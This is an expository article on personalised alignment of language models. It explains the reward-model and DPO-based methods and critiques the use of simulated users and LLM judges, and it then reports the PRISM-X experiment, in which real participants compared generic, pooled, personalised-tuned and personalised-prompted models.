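# Evaluating personalised alignment with real users instead of simulated preferences

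## Personalised alignment and the users it is tested on

Personalised alignment means training or prompting a language model so that its responses suit the preferences of the individual user. One person may want a chatbot to answer a question in three plain sentences, while another may want the caveats and the derivation. Ordinary alignment gives both people the same model, whereas a personalised system gives each a variant based on a description of the person or on their earlier choices.

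*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI services with hundreds of millions of users now personalise their responses, typically by inserting facts about the user into the system prompt, the instructions that precede the conversation. Researchers have also built methods that learn a person's tastes from preference data, and they mostly test these methods on artificial users.

### From choices to a tuned model

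The raw material is the preference pair: a prompt x, two responses A and B, and a record that somebody preferred A. From many such pairs, developers train a reward model, a network that outputs a number r(x, y) for how good response y is as an answer to x. The number is an estimate of utility, the value that a user places on a response. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, connects utilities to choices:

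P(A preferred to B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(w) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w))

A gap of 0 between the two rewards predicts that A wins 50% of the time, a gap of 1 predicts 73%, and a gap of 3 predicts 95%. Training looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only the gaps affect these probabilities. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* that rewards of 100 and 50 explain a choice exactly as well as rewards of 50 and 0. Rewards learned for different people can therefore be on different scales, which is a problem when adding them up.

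Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model to write responses with high reward, minus a penalty, weighted by a constant β, for drifting away from the starting model. The best possible solution has a simple form, with π₀ for the starting model, π for the tuned one and Z(x) for a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

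Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes a shortcut through this equation. Since it ties every reward to a probability under the tuned model, developers can put those probabilities into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of the rewards and train the language model on the pairs directly. The loss for a single pair is

−log σ( β log[π(A | x) / π₀(A | x)] − β log[π(B | x) / π₀(B | x)] )

Lowering it makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one, taking the starting model as the reference point.

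### Why one reward model follows the majority

Neither procedure uses the identity of the person who chose. In *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) use the term preference uniformity for the hidden assumption that every user has the same probability of preferring A to B. They grant that this may be reasonable for factuality or safety. For matters of taste, they prove two results about what goes wrong. If the reward function can take any value, the fitted probability that A beats B equals A's share of the recorded choices for that prompt and pair. And if a majority and a minority disagree, the fitted probability is further from the minority's true preference than from the majority's, and this gap grows with the size of the majority.

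Suppose 70 of 100 users always prefer the long answer and the other 30 always prefer the short one. The fitted probability that a user prefers the long answer is 0.7. This is off by 0.3 for the majority, whose true probability is 1, and by 0.7 for the minority, whose true probability is 0.

Li and colleagues describe this as majority voting, but the fitted probability only records the majority's share of the vote. The tuning step can then make the model give the majority's preferred answer almost every time. A fitted probability of 0.7 corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If the starting model was equally likely to write either answer, the equation for the tuned model implies that it writes the long answer 70% of the time when β = 1. When β = 0.1, the odds of a long answer rise to (7/3)^10, or roughly 4,800 to 1, and the 30 users who prefer short answers almost never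 see one. Recruiting a larger and more representative sample does not help, because it only reproduces the 70/30 split more exactly.

### Four ways of adapting a model

No single user supplies enough choices to train a separate reward model, so personalised methods have to use information from other users as well. The main families of methods differ in how they do this.

The simplest personalisation method puts user context in the prompt. Kirk and colleagues tried two versions, one with demographic facts alone and one that added a profile written by GPT-4o from the person's stated preferences, conversations and ratings. Prompting needs no training and works immediately for a new user, but it depends on what fits into a prompt. Li and colleagues also argue that people cannot fully put their preferences into words.

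A second family of methods learns a user embedding, a small block of numbers attached to each user's identifier. In P-DPO, by Li and colleagues, the model receives this block before the prompt, like a few extra words. Each embedding is either a common part plus a personal offset or a weighted mixture of vectors that all users share. Every preference pair enters the training loss twice, once with the user's own embedding and once with a generic one. New users get the generic embedding, so those without a written profile get no personalisation.

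Poddar and colleagues avoid that problem with a latent user variable, a vector z that an encoder network infers from a few of a person's labelled pairs. The encoder outputs a mean and a variance for z, and the reward model scores responses using a z drawn from that distribution. Training rewards correct prediction of the person's other choices and penalises distributions far from a fixed prior. A new user answers a handful of questions (two to eight, in their account of a deployed system), and the model needs no retraining. The variance also helps to pick informative questions. In a simulated control task, questions chosen this way gave the same performance with half as many answers. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) develops the approach further by fitting such a vector for each participant in a distributed training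 scheme.

The last family of methods writes each person's reward as a weighted sum of shared components. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) uses r_i(x, y) = Σ_j λ_ij φ_j(x, y), where the components φ_j are the same for everybody and only the weights λ_ij belong to user i. Once the components are learned, a new user's weights can be found by ordinary logistic regression on 10 to 20 answers. Some of the learned components were interpretable, including one that GPT-4 labelled "Informal vs. Formal". The drawback is that a user's weights do not change with context. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) observes that most existing work shares this limitation, although a user may want a professional tone in a technical discussion and an empathetic one in casual talk.

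### Oracle, noisy oracle, persona

Testing any of these methods requires someone to supply choices for the model to learn from and someone to judge the outcome. Artificial users can do both.

An oracle user always prefers the response with the higher value under a utility that the experimenter wrote down or chose. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for simulated robots that learn from preferences, defines it this way. Li and colleagues built oracles from ten real annotators of Reddit summaries by overwriting their choices so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three the shorter. After training, P-DPO gave those three users summaries of zero words. Li and colleagues count this as a success because an empty summary is the best response under the written utility. The result does show that the algorithm learns what the data contain, but a real person who likes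 short summaries would still object to an empty one.

A noisy-oracle user has the same kind of known utility, but random error flips or blurs some of the answers. Lee and colleagues, for example, flip one answer in ten. The error makes learning harder but leaves the utility unchanged.

A persona simulator is a language model prompted or trained to converse or judge as a described person. The description can be brief or detailed. Shenfeld and colleagues defined seven attributes with two poles each, such as verbose and concise, and gave each of 84 simulated users two traits. Li and colleagues, in a later experiment, gave GPT-4o a real participant's demographics, self-description, stated preferences and past feedback. In both cases, the simulated user's utility depends on how the language model interprets the description and is not written down explicitly. An LLM judge is a language model asked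 which of two responses is better, with or without a description of a user. An LLM judge with a description is a persona simulator used for evaluation.

Most results are reported as accuracy on held-out pairs or as win rate. To measure accuracy, researchers set aside some of a user's choices and count how often the reward model scores the response the user picked above the other. This tests the reward model alone, on existing responses, and a model that ranks those well may still write poor new ones. Win rate is the share of comparisons in which one system's response is preferred to another's. It tests what the adapted model writes, but it depends on the opponent and the judge. In a test with six preference profiles, Li and colleagues found that P-DPO beat a model trained with ordinary DPO about 91% of the time on average, and beat a model that had the user's preference stated in its prompt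 70% of the time. GPT-4 used the same profiles to label the training data and to judge the results. The win rates therefore measure how well P-DPO learned GPT-4's interpretation of six short descriptions, and they do not measure any person's satisfaction.

### How common simulated testing is, and why

Xie, Wu and colleagues write in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) that current research "relies heavily on user simulation", both for building benchmarks and for evaluating methods on them. The dataset tables in Guan and colleagues' survey fit that description. Of the ten training sets listed for personalised alignment, six have AI annotators and four have human ones. Even human labels in a training set only give a method something to learn from, and don't show whether people like the result. The same survey defines win rate as a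 judgement by a personalised language model and lists human evaluation as a different method, whose weaknesses are "high subjectivity and variance" and poor scalability. Subjectivity is an odd fault to list here, because where people really differ, disagreement between raters is part of what the test should measure.

The complaint about scale is better founded. Xie and colleagues cite the difficulty of collecting large amounts of feedback from real users. Lee and colleagues judged human input prohibitive for a benchmark because developers need to try out candidate algorithms quickly. They add that a real person's reward function is inaccessible, so there is no true score to check against. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) calls LLM judges "scalable, internally consistent, and inexpensive", but warns that they favour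 whichever response comes first. Some methods also need data that real collections rarely contain. Shenfeld and colleagues' method, for example, learns its shared components from many users' verdicts on the same pair of responses. In PRISM, a large public set of real people's ratings, each participant wrote their own prompts, so the team used language models to add 50 synthetic verdicts for each prompt.

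These are good reasons for simulating users during development, but weaker reasons for never asking real people at the end. Kirk and colleagues paid 530 participants £12 an hour for a session that took 52 minutes on average, or about £5,500 in total. A developer could not repeat that for every variant of a method, and the same people have to be willing to come back, but many research groups could manage a single final test.

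Evaluating personalisation without real users could hide a failure. Zhang, Liu and August (2026) report in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* that most existing work uses synthetic personas, simulated users or LLM judges instead of human input. When they collected human judgements, raters found the personalised response no better than the generic one in 54.6% of cases, while LLM judges widely rated the personalised responses as better.

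An early trial with real users was more encouraging. Shenfeld and colleagues showed 28 volunteers 30 pairs of responses each, learned each volunteer's weights from the first 15 choices and used the last 15 as the test. The volunteers preferred the response adapted to them over GPT-4o's default 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57% to 77%. But the trial compared the adapted responses only with the default, and a change that nearly everyone likes would also beat the default without being personalised. It therefore remains open whether real users would be better served by a model adapted to each of them than by either the generic model or one tuned on everybody's preferences together.

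## Why users with known utilities misrepresent real differences between people

The oracle user comes from preference-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent such as a simulated robot learns from comparisons between short clips of its own behaviour. The simulator already contains a reward function, so a program can replace the human labeller by adding up the reward over each clip and picking the clip with the higher total. Lee and colleagues report that earlier work, including the 2017 method by Christiano and colleagues on which RLHF builds, used this perfect labeller for testing.

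The substitution made sense there because the task had a single correct score, set by the reward function, and a labeller who disagreed with it was wrong. It also made results easy to measure. Lee and colleagues divide the return of an agent trained on preferences by the return of an agent trained on the true reward, so a value of 1 means that learning from comparisons worked as well as learning from the true reward. In personalised alignment, however, two users who disagree about a chatbot's answer can both be right about what they want. A test with simulated users can show whether adapting to such disagreements helps people only if the simulated users disagree in the way that people do.

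### Random error around a fixed utility

Lee and colleagues considered perfect labellers unrealistic, so they also tested algorithms on imperfect ones. Gao, Alon and Metzler adapted the idea to text in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024). They had no task reward, so they trained a large reward model on human preference pairs, treated its scores as the truth and added three kinds of error. The table shows how often each resulting noisy-oracle user picks A, the response with higher utility, when the gap between u(A) and u(B) is small, medium or large.

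| Noisy-oracle user | Probability of picking A | Gap 0.2 | Gap 1 | Gap 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random flip, ε = 0.1 | 1 − ε | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Boltzmann, γ = 1 | σ((u(A) − u(B)) / γ) | 55% | 73% | 95% |
| Gaussian, δ = 1 | Φ((u(A) − u(B)) / (√2 · δ)) | 56% | 76% | 98% |

A random flip is as likely when the choice is obvious as when it is close. Boltzmann and Gaussian users mostly make mistakes when the two responses are nearly equal in value. The temperature γ controls how often the Boltzmann user makes them. When γ is near zero, this user almost always picks the response with the higher utility, and when γ is very high, the user picks almost at random. The Gaussian user misjudges each utility by an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation δ. The difference between two such errors has variance 2δ², which explains the √2 in the formula, where Φ is the cumulative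 distribution function of the standard normal.

Gao and colleagues used these labels, with error rates from 5% to 50%, to tune a model with DPO for summarisation and dialogue. Even when 45% of the labels were wrong, the tuned model beat the starting model in more than half of the comparisons, as scored by the reward model that defined which labels were correct. Below an error rate of 30%, a ten-point increase in the error rate lowered the win rate by less than ten percentage points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. At a given error rate, the kind of error made no significant difference.

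Training still works with so much error because independent errors cancel out. If a user has a 30% chance of answering any question wrongly, the majority of five answers is right about 84% of the time, and the majority of 25 about 98%. Poddar and colleagues saw something similar with variational preference learning (VPL), their method for inferring a user's tastes from a few labelled pairs. When they flipped a quarter of those labels, VPL still predicted choices better than reward models without personalisation, and its accuracy improved with more pairs per user.

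People also depart from any simple utility in ways that do not average out over repeated labels. An experimenter might model a user as preferring long answers when she wants short ones for casual questions. If 30% of her questions are casual, she contradicts the written utility as often as the user with the 30% error rate. But she gives the same reply each time she is asked about the same casual question, so the majority of 25 replies is no closer to the written utility than one reply. More labels only give a more precise estimate of a utility that is wrong for her.

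Lee and colleagues include one labeller with a consistent bias, who gives more weight to the end of a clip than to its beginning. This makes the test harder, but it still involves only one labeller and one task, and the bias is treated as a defect to overcome. Gao and colleagues also treat differences between people as defects, because they define noise as disagreement with a reference such as an expert's preference. They cite a finding that 19% to 37% of crowd workers' preferences on one benchmark are noisy in this sense. Some of those workers probably misread a response, while others may have wanted something different from the expert, but the error rate counts both as noise.

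### Two populations with identical pooled data

Suppose 100 people choose between long and short answers. In a divided population, 60 always choose the long answer and 40 always choose the short one. In an undecided population, everyone chooses the long answer at random 60% of the time. Pooling the choices gives 60% for long answers in both cases, and so produces the same reward model. The best single policy gives everyone long answers, which matches 60% of choices in either population.

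Perfect personalisation raises the match rate to 100% in the divided population, because each person gets the length they always want. The rate stays at 60% in the undecided population, because the long answer is still the best option for each person and matches their choice only 60% of the time.

The general rule is short. Let p_i be the probability that person i picks the long answer, and p̄ the average of these probabilities. Then the best achievable share of satisfied choices is

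- with one policy for everybody: max(p̄, 1 − p̄)
- with a policy for each person: the average of max(p_i, 1 − p_i)

Pooled data only contain p̄, but the benefit of personalisation depends on how the p_i are spread around it. Real groups probably lie between the two extremes. If 60 people pick the long answer 80% of the time and the other 40 pick it 30% of the time, the pooled share is again 60%, and perfect personalisation raises the share of satisfied choices to 76%.

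Personalisation can even do harm. Suppose a system asks each person to choose once between a long and a short answer, then always gives them the length they chose. In the divided population, this satisfies everyone. In the undecided population, the 60% who happen to choose long are then satisfied 60% of the time, and the 40% who happen to choose short are satisfied 40% of the time. Overall satisfaction is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%, which is worse than the 60% from giving everyone long answers. A developer who tests only on perfect oracles will miss this failure.

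The designer of a simulation decides how its users' preferences differ, and so sets the possible gain from personalisation in advance. Oracle users with opposed utilities disagree consistently, while noisy-oracle users who share a utility disagree only because of noise in their answers. To find out which case real users resemble, researchers need several judgements from each person, including repeated answers to the same question.

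### Differences chosen by the experimenter

Poddar and colleagues built their language-model users from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that scores responses separately on attributes such as helpfulness and honesty. One simulated user always prefers the more helpful response, and another always prefers the more honest one. A larger version has four users, each of whom judges responses on a single attribute. The researchers then removed the pairs of responses on which all users agreed or had no preference.

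This filter determines how well a model without personalisation can do. When there are two users, they disagree on every remaining pair, so ranking a pair the same way for both is right for one and wrong for the other. If both users are equally common in the test, the expected accuracy is 50%. An ordinary reward model based on GPT-2 scored 49.8%, and VPL scored 74.8%. With four users, some of whom still agreed on some pairs, the ordinary model scored 53.5% and VPL scored 61.5%.

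In a simpler dataset from the same work, two simulated users rank cats, dogs, birds and rabbits. They agree on the best and worst pets but disagree about the two in the middle. VPL predicted every choice correctly. The ordinary reward model reached 63% on the pairs that divide the users and 95% when the test also included the pairs on which they agree. VPL's gain was therefore 37 points or 5 points, depending on which pairs the experimenter includes.

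The filter is reasonable for testing an algorithm, because pairs on which everyone agrees don't help distinguish one user from another. Poddar and colleagues also knew which user had produced each choice, so they could check whether the model's internal representations of the users fell into separate clusters. If the clusters had overlapped, they could have looked for a fault in the method without wondering whether the participants had been careless.

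But the accuracy gain is weak evidence of how much people would benefit. Most people probably want both helpfulness and honesty, not one regardless of the other. Two users who weigh these attributes a little differently would agree on many of the pairs that divide a user who cares only about helpfulness from one who cares only about honesty. Poddar and colleagues name the lack of realistic preference data from diverse users at scale as a key limitation, which forced them to create their own datasets. Their main experiments include no comparison with real people.

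### Users who fit the method's assumptions

Simulated users can also be too easy a test because they make choices exactly as the method assumes. In a small demonstration, Poddar and colleagues created four annotators, each with a bell-shaped reward function, and drew their choices from the Bradley-Terry formula. VPL fits that same formula with an added variable for the user, and it recovered all four curves. Such a test is useful because failure when the assumptions hold means that the method is flawed or needs more data. But success doesn't show how the method performs when a person's utility changes with the topic, or when someone's choices don't follow from a single utility at all.

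PersonalLLM, a testbed by Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024), in *PersonalLLM*, avoids hand-picked attributes. It contains 10,402 open-ended prompts with eight responses each from strong language models of the time, so that the differences between responses would be less about quality and more about taste. Ten existing reward models score every response, and the utility of simulated user i is a weighted sum of their scores:

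R_i(x, y) = Σ_b w_ib · RM_b(x, y)

The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random sets of weights that add up to one. A single parameter, α, controls how much users differ. When α is very small, each user is nearly a copy of one of the ten reward models, and when it is large, all users have similar tastes. Zollo and colleagues used α = 0.05 and 1,000 simulated users in their main experiments.

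In PersonalLLM, the experimenter no longer chooses the specific traits, such as formality, on which people differ. But α still sets how much users disagree, and the ten reward models determine the ways in which they can disagree. Developers usually train such models to recognise generally good answers, so when two of them disagree, one may just be wrong. The formula also has the same form as the weighted sum of shared components that Shenfeld and colleagues fit to each user, so every user in PersonalLLM satisfies the central assumption of methods like theirs.

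Researchers can use known utilities to deliberately break a method's assumptions. Lee and colleagues did this with six simulated labellers: a perfect one, one with Boltzmann error, one who flips 10% of answers, one who skips pairs in which both clips are poor, one who declares ties and one who overweights the end of the clip. The learning algorithms were not given the labeller's type. Two leading algorithms did fairly well with correct labels but often did poorly with wrong ones. Testing all six labellers on four tasks, with ten runs per combination, takes 240 training runs for each algorithm, and each run needs fresh labels, which a program can supply immediately.

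Zollo and colleagues defend simulation by comparing PersonalLLM to ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark in which systems must tell apart 120 breeds of dog, though they do not present their simulated users as faithful models of people. They argue that telling breeds apart has little practical use, yet progress on ImageNet implied progress on real applications. The analogy is plausible but untested for PersonalLLM. ImageNet's dog photographs show real dogs and have correct labels, whereas PersonalLLM's users are simulated. The comparison would be justified if the methods that do best on PersonalLLM also did best with real people, and finding that out requires a test with people.

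### One description for the user and the judge

Persona simulators define each user by a written description instead of a formula. *PERSONA* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) bases each of its 1,586 simulated users on US census survey data. A program then adds personality traits, values and quirks, and GPT-4 fills in open-ended details such as lifestyle. The prompts come from PRISM, the collection of real people's conversations. Castricato and colleagues kept 3,868 of its 8,011 prompts, after dropping very short ones, those that were not questions and those that GPT-4 classified as unlikely to divide opinion.

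GPT-4 then answers a prompt without seeing the persona, and rewrites the answer to reflect the persona's values. The dataset records the rewritten answer as the one the persona prefers. When GPT-4 played the persona and compared the two answers, it chose the rewritten one 96% of the time. High agreement is expected, because the same model had rewritten the answer using the same persona description.

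Castricato and colleagues also asked 80 people to each read one of 20 personas and imitate it while choosing between answers to ten questions. The researchers compared these choices with those of several language models playing the same personas, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For GPT-4, most values lay between 0.6 and 0.8, so people and GPT-4 interpret a description in similar ways. But the participants never gave their own preferences, and a real person who fits the description might choose differently from everyone who imitated it.

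In the main benchmark run, the model under test receives the same persona as the LLM judge. Models without the persona score only about 5%. The test therefore measures how well a model writes for a description that the judge also receives. If GPT-4 associates retired farmers with folksy language, the preferred answers will contain it, a model trained on them will produce it, and the judge will score it highly. The score would be the same even if real retired farmers found that language patronising.

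Castricato and colleagues used GPT-4 at every stage to evaluate models under the same preferences that had generated the data, so that other researchers could reproduce the results. This is a fair way to test whether a method can learn a given set of preferences, but they acknowledge that the simulated feedback may not match what real people prefer.

A rubric can play the same double role as a persona. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,830 questions from LaMP-QA, which pairs each question with the user's earlier questions and a rubric of points the answer should cover for that user. Gemini-3-Flash wrote one response to satisfy the rubric and another to avoid it. A reward model passes if it scores the rubric-following response higher.

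Five human annotators used a rubric to rate all 5,660 responses from 1 to 5. The preferred responses averaged between 4.8 and 4.9, and the rejected ones between 1.4 and 1.5. Because the rubric was somebody else's, these ratings show that the responses follow or violate it as intended, but not which response the person who asked the question would have liked.

In Ma and colleagues' ratings, the rejected responses scored 0.3 to 0.7 points lower than the chosen ones on factuality, relevance and helpfulness. This suggests that the two responses differ in general quality as well as in how well they suit the user, although Ma and colleagues conclude that they differ only in how well they suit the user. The best reward model picked the right response in 72% to 76% of cases without any information about the user, which Ma and colleagues attribute to an overlap between personal rubrics and general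 standards for a good answer. A reward model can therefore score far above 50% on this benchmark without personalising anything. Gemini-3-Flash reached 98% to 99% with the rubric in the prompt, which confirms that a model can solve the task when it is given the criteria that determine the right answer.

Ma and colleagues also tested whether their benchmark predicts a reward model's usefulness in practice. Each of six reward models picked the best of 16 responses from a small language model, and an LLM judge with the user's rubric scored the picks. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and these scores was 0.26. It was 0.37 when the reward models guided reinforcement learning instead. Two older benchmarks had correlations between 0.03 and 0.14, but they didn't use the judge's rubrics, which may explain part of the difference. The correlations are also weak for a group of six, and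 the model with the lowest benchmark accuracy came second in both practical tests.

The same work offers some evidence that success on one set of artificial users does not guarantee success on another. With a 3-billion-parameter base model, VPL scored between 54% and 57%, while a plain Bradley-Terry reward model scored between 69% and 71%. VPL had led by 25 points on Poddar and colleagues' two-attribute users. The comparison isn't entirely fair to VPL, because each user in the new benchmark asked only one question, and Ma and colleagues had to replace the labelled pairs from which VPL normally infers a user's tastes. With an 8-billion-parameter base model, VPL led in two of three subject areas.

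In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) trained models on 14,000 real conversations, using each follow-up message as a hint about what was wrong with the previous response. Scores on general benchmarks mostly rose. Even with this real data, they tested personalisation on simulated users with distinct preferences. Old conversations are of limited use for that test because they cannot show whether a user likes an adapted model they have never tried.

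### Whom the personas represent

A review of 63 studies that used personas as simulated users, presented at the AIES conference on AI, ethics and society, found that only 35% discussed how representative their personas were. PERSONA is one of the more careful studies, since its demographics follow the US census. But Castricato and colleagues note that its personas cover only the United States, and that GPT-4 may play members of marginalised groups less well.

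Personas with a correct mix of ages and occupations may still have the wrong mix of preferences, because the census doesn't record preferences such as a liking for bullet points. Zollo and colleagues found signs that personas are too similar to one another. They prompted a reward model with 500 personas from a public collection and had each persona choose among eight responses to each prompt. A majority of personas chose the same response on close to 90% of prompts, compared with about half for PersonalLLM's simulated users. Persona simulators may therefore understate the possible gain from personalisation, while a test that leaves out everything users agree on overstates it. However, both kinds of user were artificial, so the comparison doesn't show which is closer to real people.

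Personas do make large evaluations easier to run. PERSONA contains 200 preference pairs for each persona, or 317,200 in total. A comparable study with people would need 200 judgements from each of 1,586 participants. Anyone can also rerun the persona evaluation on a new model the next day.

Zollo and colleagues put survey questions from OpinionQA to PersonalLLM's simulated users and compared their answers with those of the large and diverse group of people in that dataset. For each question, they measured the distance between the simulated and real distributions of answers, and subtracted it from 1 to get a representativeness score. The simulated users scored 0.839 for the US population as a whole, higher than any language model in the original OpinionQA study, and did better than those models for 59 of 60 demographic groups.

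This is the only one of the four testbeds whose human check uses people's own opinions, but those opinions are about topics such as hiring by computer rather than chatbot responses. The score also compares whole groups. If 60% of real people choose one answer to a survey question, a simulated population in which 60% of users always choose that answer gets the same score as one in which every user chooses it 60% of the time.

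## A full test with real people: the PRISM-X experiment

Testing whether it is worthwhile to adapt a model to each person requires people who have already recorded their preferences and will come back to judge the result. Kirk and colleagues found such people through PRISM, the dataset that supplied Castricato and colleagues' prompts. PRISM links every rating to the person who gave it, and 530 of those people returned in September 2025 to compare four language models in the PRISM-X experiment. Two of the models had learned from ratings that these participants and others gave in 2023.

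### The participants and their earlier ratings

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, including samples chosen to match the census in the UK and the US. Participants first answered a survey about their background and how they wanted an AI model to behave. They then talked with language models, writing their own prompts, rating the responses and giving more detailed feedback. The study took each person 70 minutes on average and paid £9 an hour, or about £16,000 in total. The study produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated responses, or roughly five conversations and 46 ratings per person.

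Many preference datasets record that somebody preferred one response to another but not who that person was. PRISM keeps an identifier and a profile for each participant, so developers can train a model on a person's choices and later ask the same person whether they like the model. The profile includes a "system string", a short text in which the participant tells an AI model how to behave.

About 35% of the original group came back. They closely resembled the full group in gender, ethnicity and education but were a little older, with 26% aged 55 or over, compared with 20% in 2023. They were born in 52 countries and lived in 32.

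### The four models

The generic model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and its system prompt contained nothing about the user. For pooled tuning, the researchers used ordinary DPO to train this model on all users' PRISM preferences together.

Personalised tuning used the same starting model, data and training settings, but the training method was Li and colleagues' P-DPO. Each user's embedding consisted of ten soft tokens, which are vectors placed before the prompt and processed like words. The embedding was a weighted mixture of ten sets of tokens shared by all users, so someone with few ratings could benefit from the ratings of similar people.

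For personalised prompting, the researchers put facts about the user into the system prompt of either the 8-billion-parameter model or the 70-billion-parameter model from the same family. The prompt with only demographic facts averaged 175 tokens, and the one with GPT-4o's profile of the user averaged 581.

The pooled model is the most useful comparison in this design, and Shenfeld and colleagues' trial with 28 volunteers had no equivalent. It learned from the same ratings as the personalised model but didn't know who gave them, so any gain over the pooled model should come from the user-specific part of the tuning.

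### What participants did

Each participant completed four trials, one for each type of conversation: unguided, about values, about something controversial, and about their emotional wellbeing. The training data contained no conversations about emotional wellbeing, so these trials tested whether the benefits of tuning carry over to new subjects.

In the opening choice of each trial, the participant wrote a message and saw one response from each of the four models, without knowing which model was which. They picked the response they liked most and the one that felt most personalised. In the multi-turn phase, they had two minutes to continue the conversation with all four models and could divide their time and messages as they liked.

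In the assessment phase, participants ranked the four models, first by preference and then by how personalised they felt. They also rated each model from 0 to 100 on preference, how engaging it was and how likely it was to be personalised to them. Finally, they stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each model, up to $10. The order of the models was random in each trial, so a slight tendency to favour the last position could not systematically help any model.

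The payment question followed the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, which gives people a reason to answer honestly. A participant bids on each of the four models, and the system picks one model at random. If the bid for that model is at least as high as a fixed cost price, the participant gets the subscription and pays the cost price, not the bid. Participants do best by bidding what the subscription is worth to them, because a lower bid could lose them a worthwhile purchase and a higher bid could make them pay more than it is worth.

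### Which models people preferred

Participants preferred both tuned models to the generic one, and the generic one to personalised prompting. The order was the same on every explicit measure. Figures in the table are relative to the generic model, except those in the first row.

| Measure | Generic | Pooled tuning | Personalised tuning | Personalised prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of opening choices | 22.0% | 28.5% | 31.8% | 17.7% |
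| Odds ratio, opening choice | 1 | 1.31 | 1.46 | 0.80 |
| Odds ratio, ranked first after conversation | 1 | 1.60 | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| Preference rating, 0 to 100 | 0 | +4.33 | +5.78 | −3.61 |
| Weekly willingness to pay | $0 | +$0.33 | +$0.43 | −$0.22 |

An odds ratio of 1.46 means that participants chose the personalised model's response 1.46 times as often as the generic model's, after adjusting for failed responses. The raw shares give nearly the same ratio (31.8 / 22.0 = 1.45). All the differences from the generic model in the table are statistically significant. The advantage of tuning was similar in all four types of conversation, including conversations about emotional wellbeing.

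Personalised tuning had a much smaller advantage over pooled tuning. When participants' opening choice was one of these two models, they chose the personalised one about 53% of the time (p = 0.045, or 0.054 after correcting for multiple comparisons). After the full conversation, the difference in first rankings was not significant (p = 0.31), and the fitted probability that a participant would rank the personalised model above the pooled one was 51%. Willingness to pay differed by 10 cents a week (corrected p = 0.052).

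After correction, the personalised model differed significantly from the pooled model only in its ratings, which were 1.46 points higher for preference, 1.77 for engagement and 1.45 for how personalised the model seemed. Pooled tuning alone achieved three quarters of the personalised model's 5.78-point gain in preference. The remaining 1.46 points are small compared with the unexplained variation in individual ratings, which had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so a smaller study could easily have missed them.

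Technical failures make the rating gap harder to interpret. In 6.7% of conversations, a model failed to respond at least once, usually because no graphics processor was available. A failure in the first turn lowered a model's rating by about 56 points, and the pooled model failed more often than the others. The researchers adjusted for failures in their main analysis, and the overall order of the models stayed the same when they handled failures in other ways.

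But the gap between the two tuned models depends heavily on this choice. With no adjustment, the personalised model leads by 4.0 points in ratings, compared with 1.5 in the main analysis. The lead is 0.9 points without the failed conversations, 0.7 without any trial that had a failure, and 0.4 without any participant who met one. The standard error in the main analysis is about 0.7, so chance alone could produce any of the last three leads. The lead at the opening choice is steadier, with odds at least 11% higher under every approach.

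Kirk and colleagues did not find that pooling a diverse group's preferences served many people badly. They had reason to expect it, because members of such a group want contradictory things, as in the 70/30 example of long and short answers. They suggest that people share enough preferences for pooled tuning to benefit most of them.

However, the personalised model may also have missed real differences between users. It learned from only about 46 ratings per person and could only describe each user as a mixture of ten shared patterns. The pooled model had also trained on these participants' choices. Kirk and colleagues point out that if people returned to the same topics in the same style, the pooled model may already have been partly adapted to them. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much a better method or more data from each person could help.

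### Why a feeling of personalisation is weak evidence

In the most surprising result, participants chose the pooled model's opening response as the most personalised 1.51 times as often as the generic model's, even though the pooled model had no information about who was using it. They chose the response from personalised prompting, the only method that gave the model a written description of the user, 0.80 times as often as the generic model's.

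In 79.4% of trials, participants picked the same response as their favourite and as the most personalised. This may be because a response that answers the question well feels as if it was written for the person who asked. Whatever the reason, an evaluator who asks only whether a system feels personalised could easily mistake a generic improvement for personalisation.

### How well the measures agreed

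Kirk and colleagues checked whether different measures identified the same favourite model for a given participant and type of conversation. Agreement was highest between ratings and willingness to pay, at 72.3%. That is far above the 25% expected by chance with four models, but people were not fully consistent even within a few minutes. The model a participant rated highest matched their explicit first choice in 68.8% of trials. Some inconsistency is natural when two models are almost equally good.

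The researchers also recorded participants' behaviour, including which model they replied to first after the opening responses, how many messages they sent to each model and how much they wrote. Agreement between these explicit measures and behaviour was only about 30% to 39%. Participants sent the personalised model 0.1 more messages and 13 more characters per conversation than the generic model, which received about 2.9 messages and 181 characters in an unguided chat. The pooled model had no significant increase over the generic one on any of the behavioural measures, even though people clearly preferred it.

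Kirk and colleagues conclude that evaluations should not rely on self-reported preferences alone, because people's stated preferences may differ from those they show in their behaviour. The warning is sensible, but behaviour in this experiment is hard to interpret. Someone may write more to a model because the conversation is interesting or because the last answer didn't address what they asked. Participants also had only two minutes to share between four conversations, so they had little opportunity to show a preference by staying longer in one.

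### Length, detail and flattery

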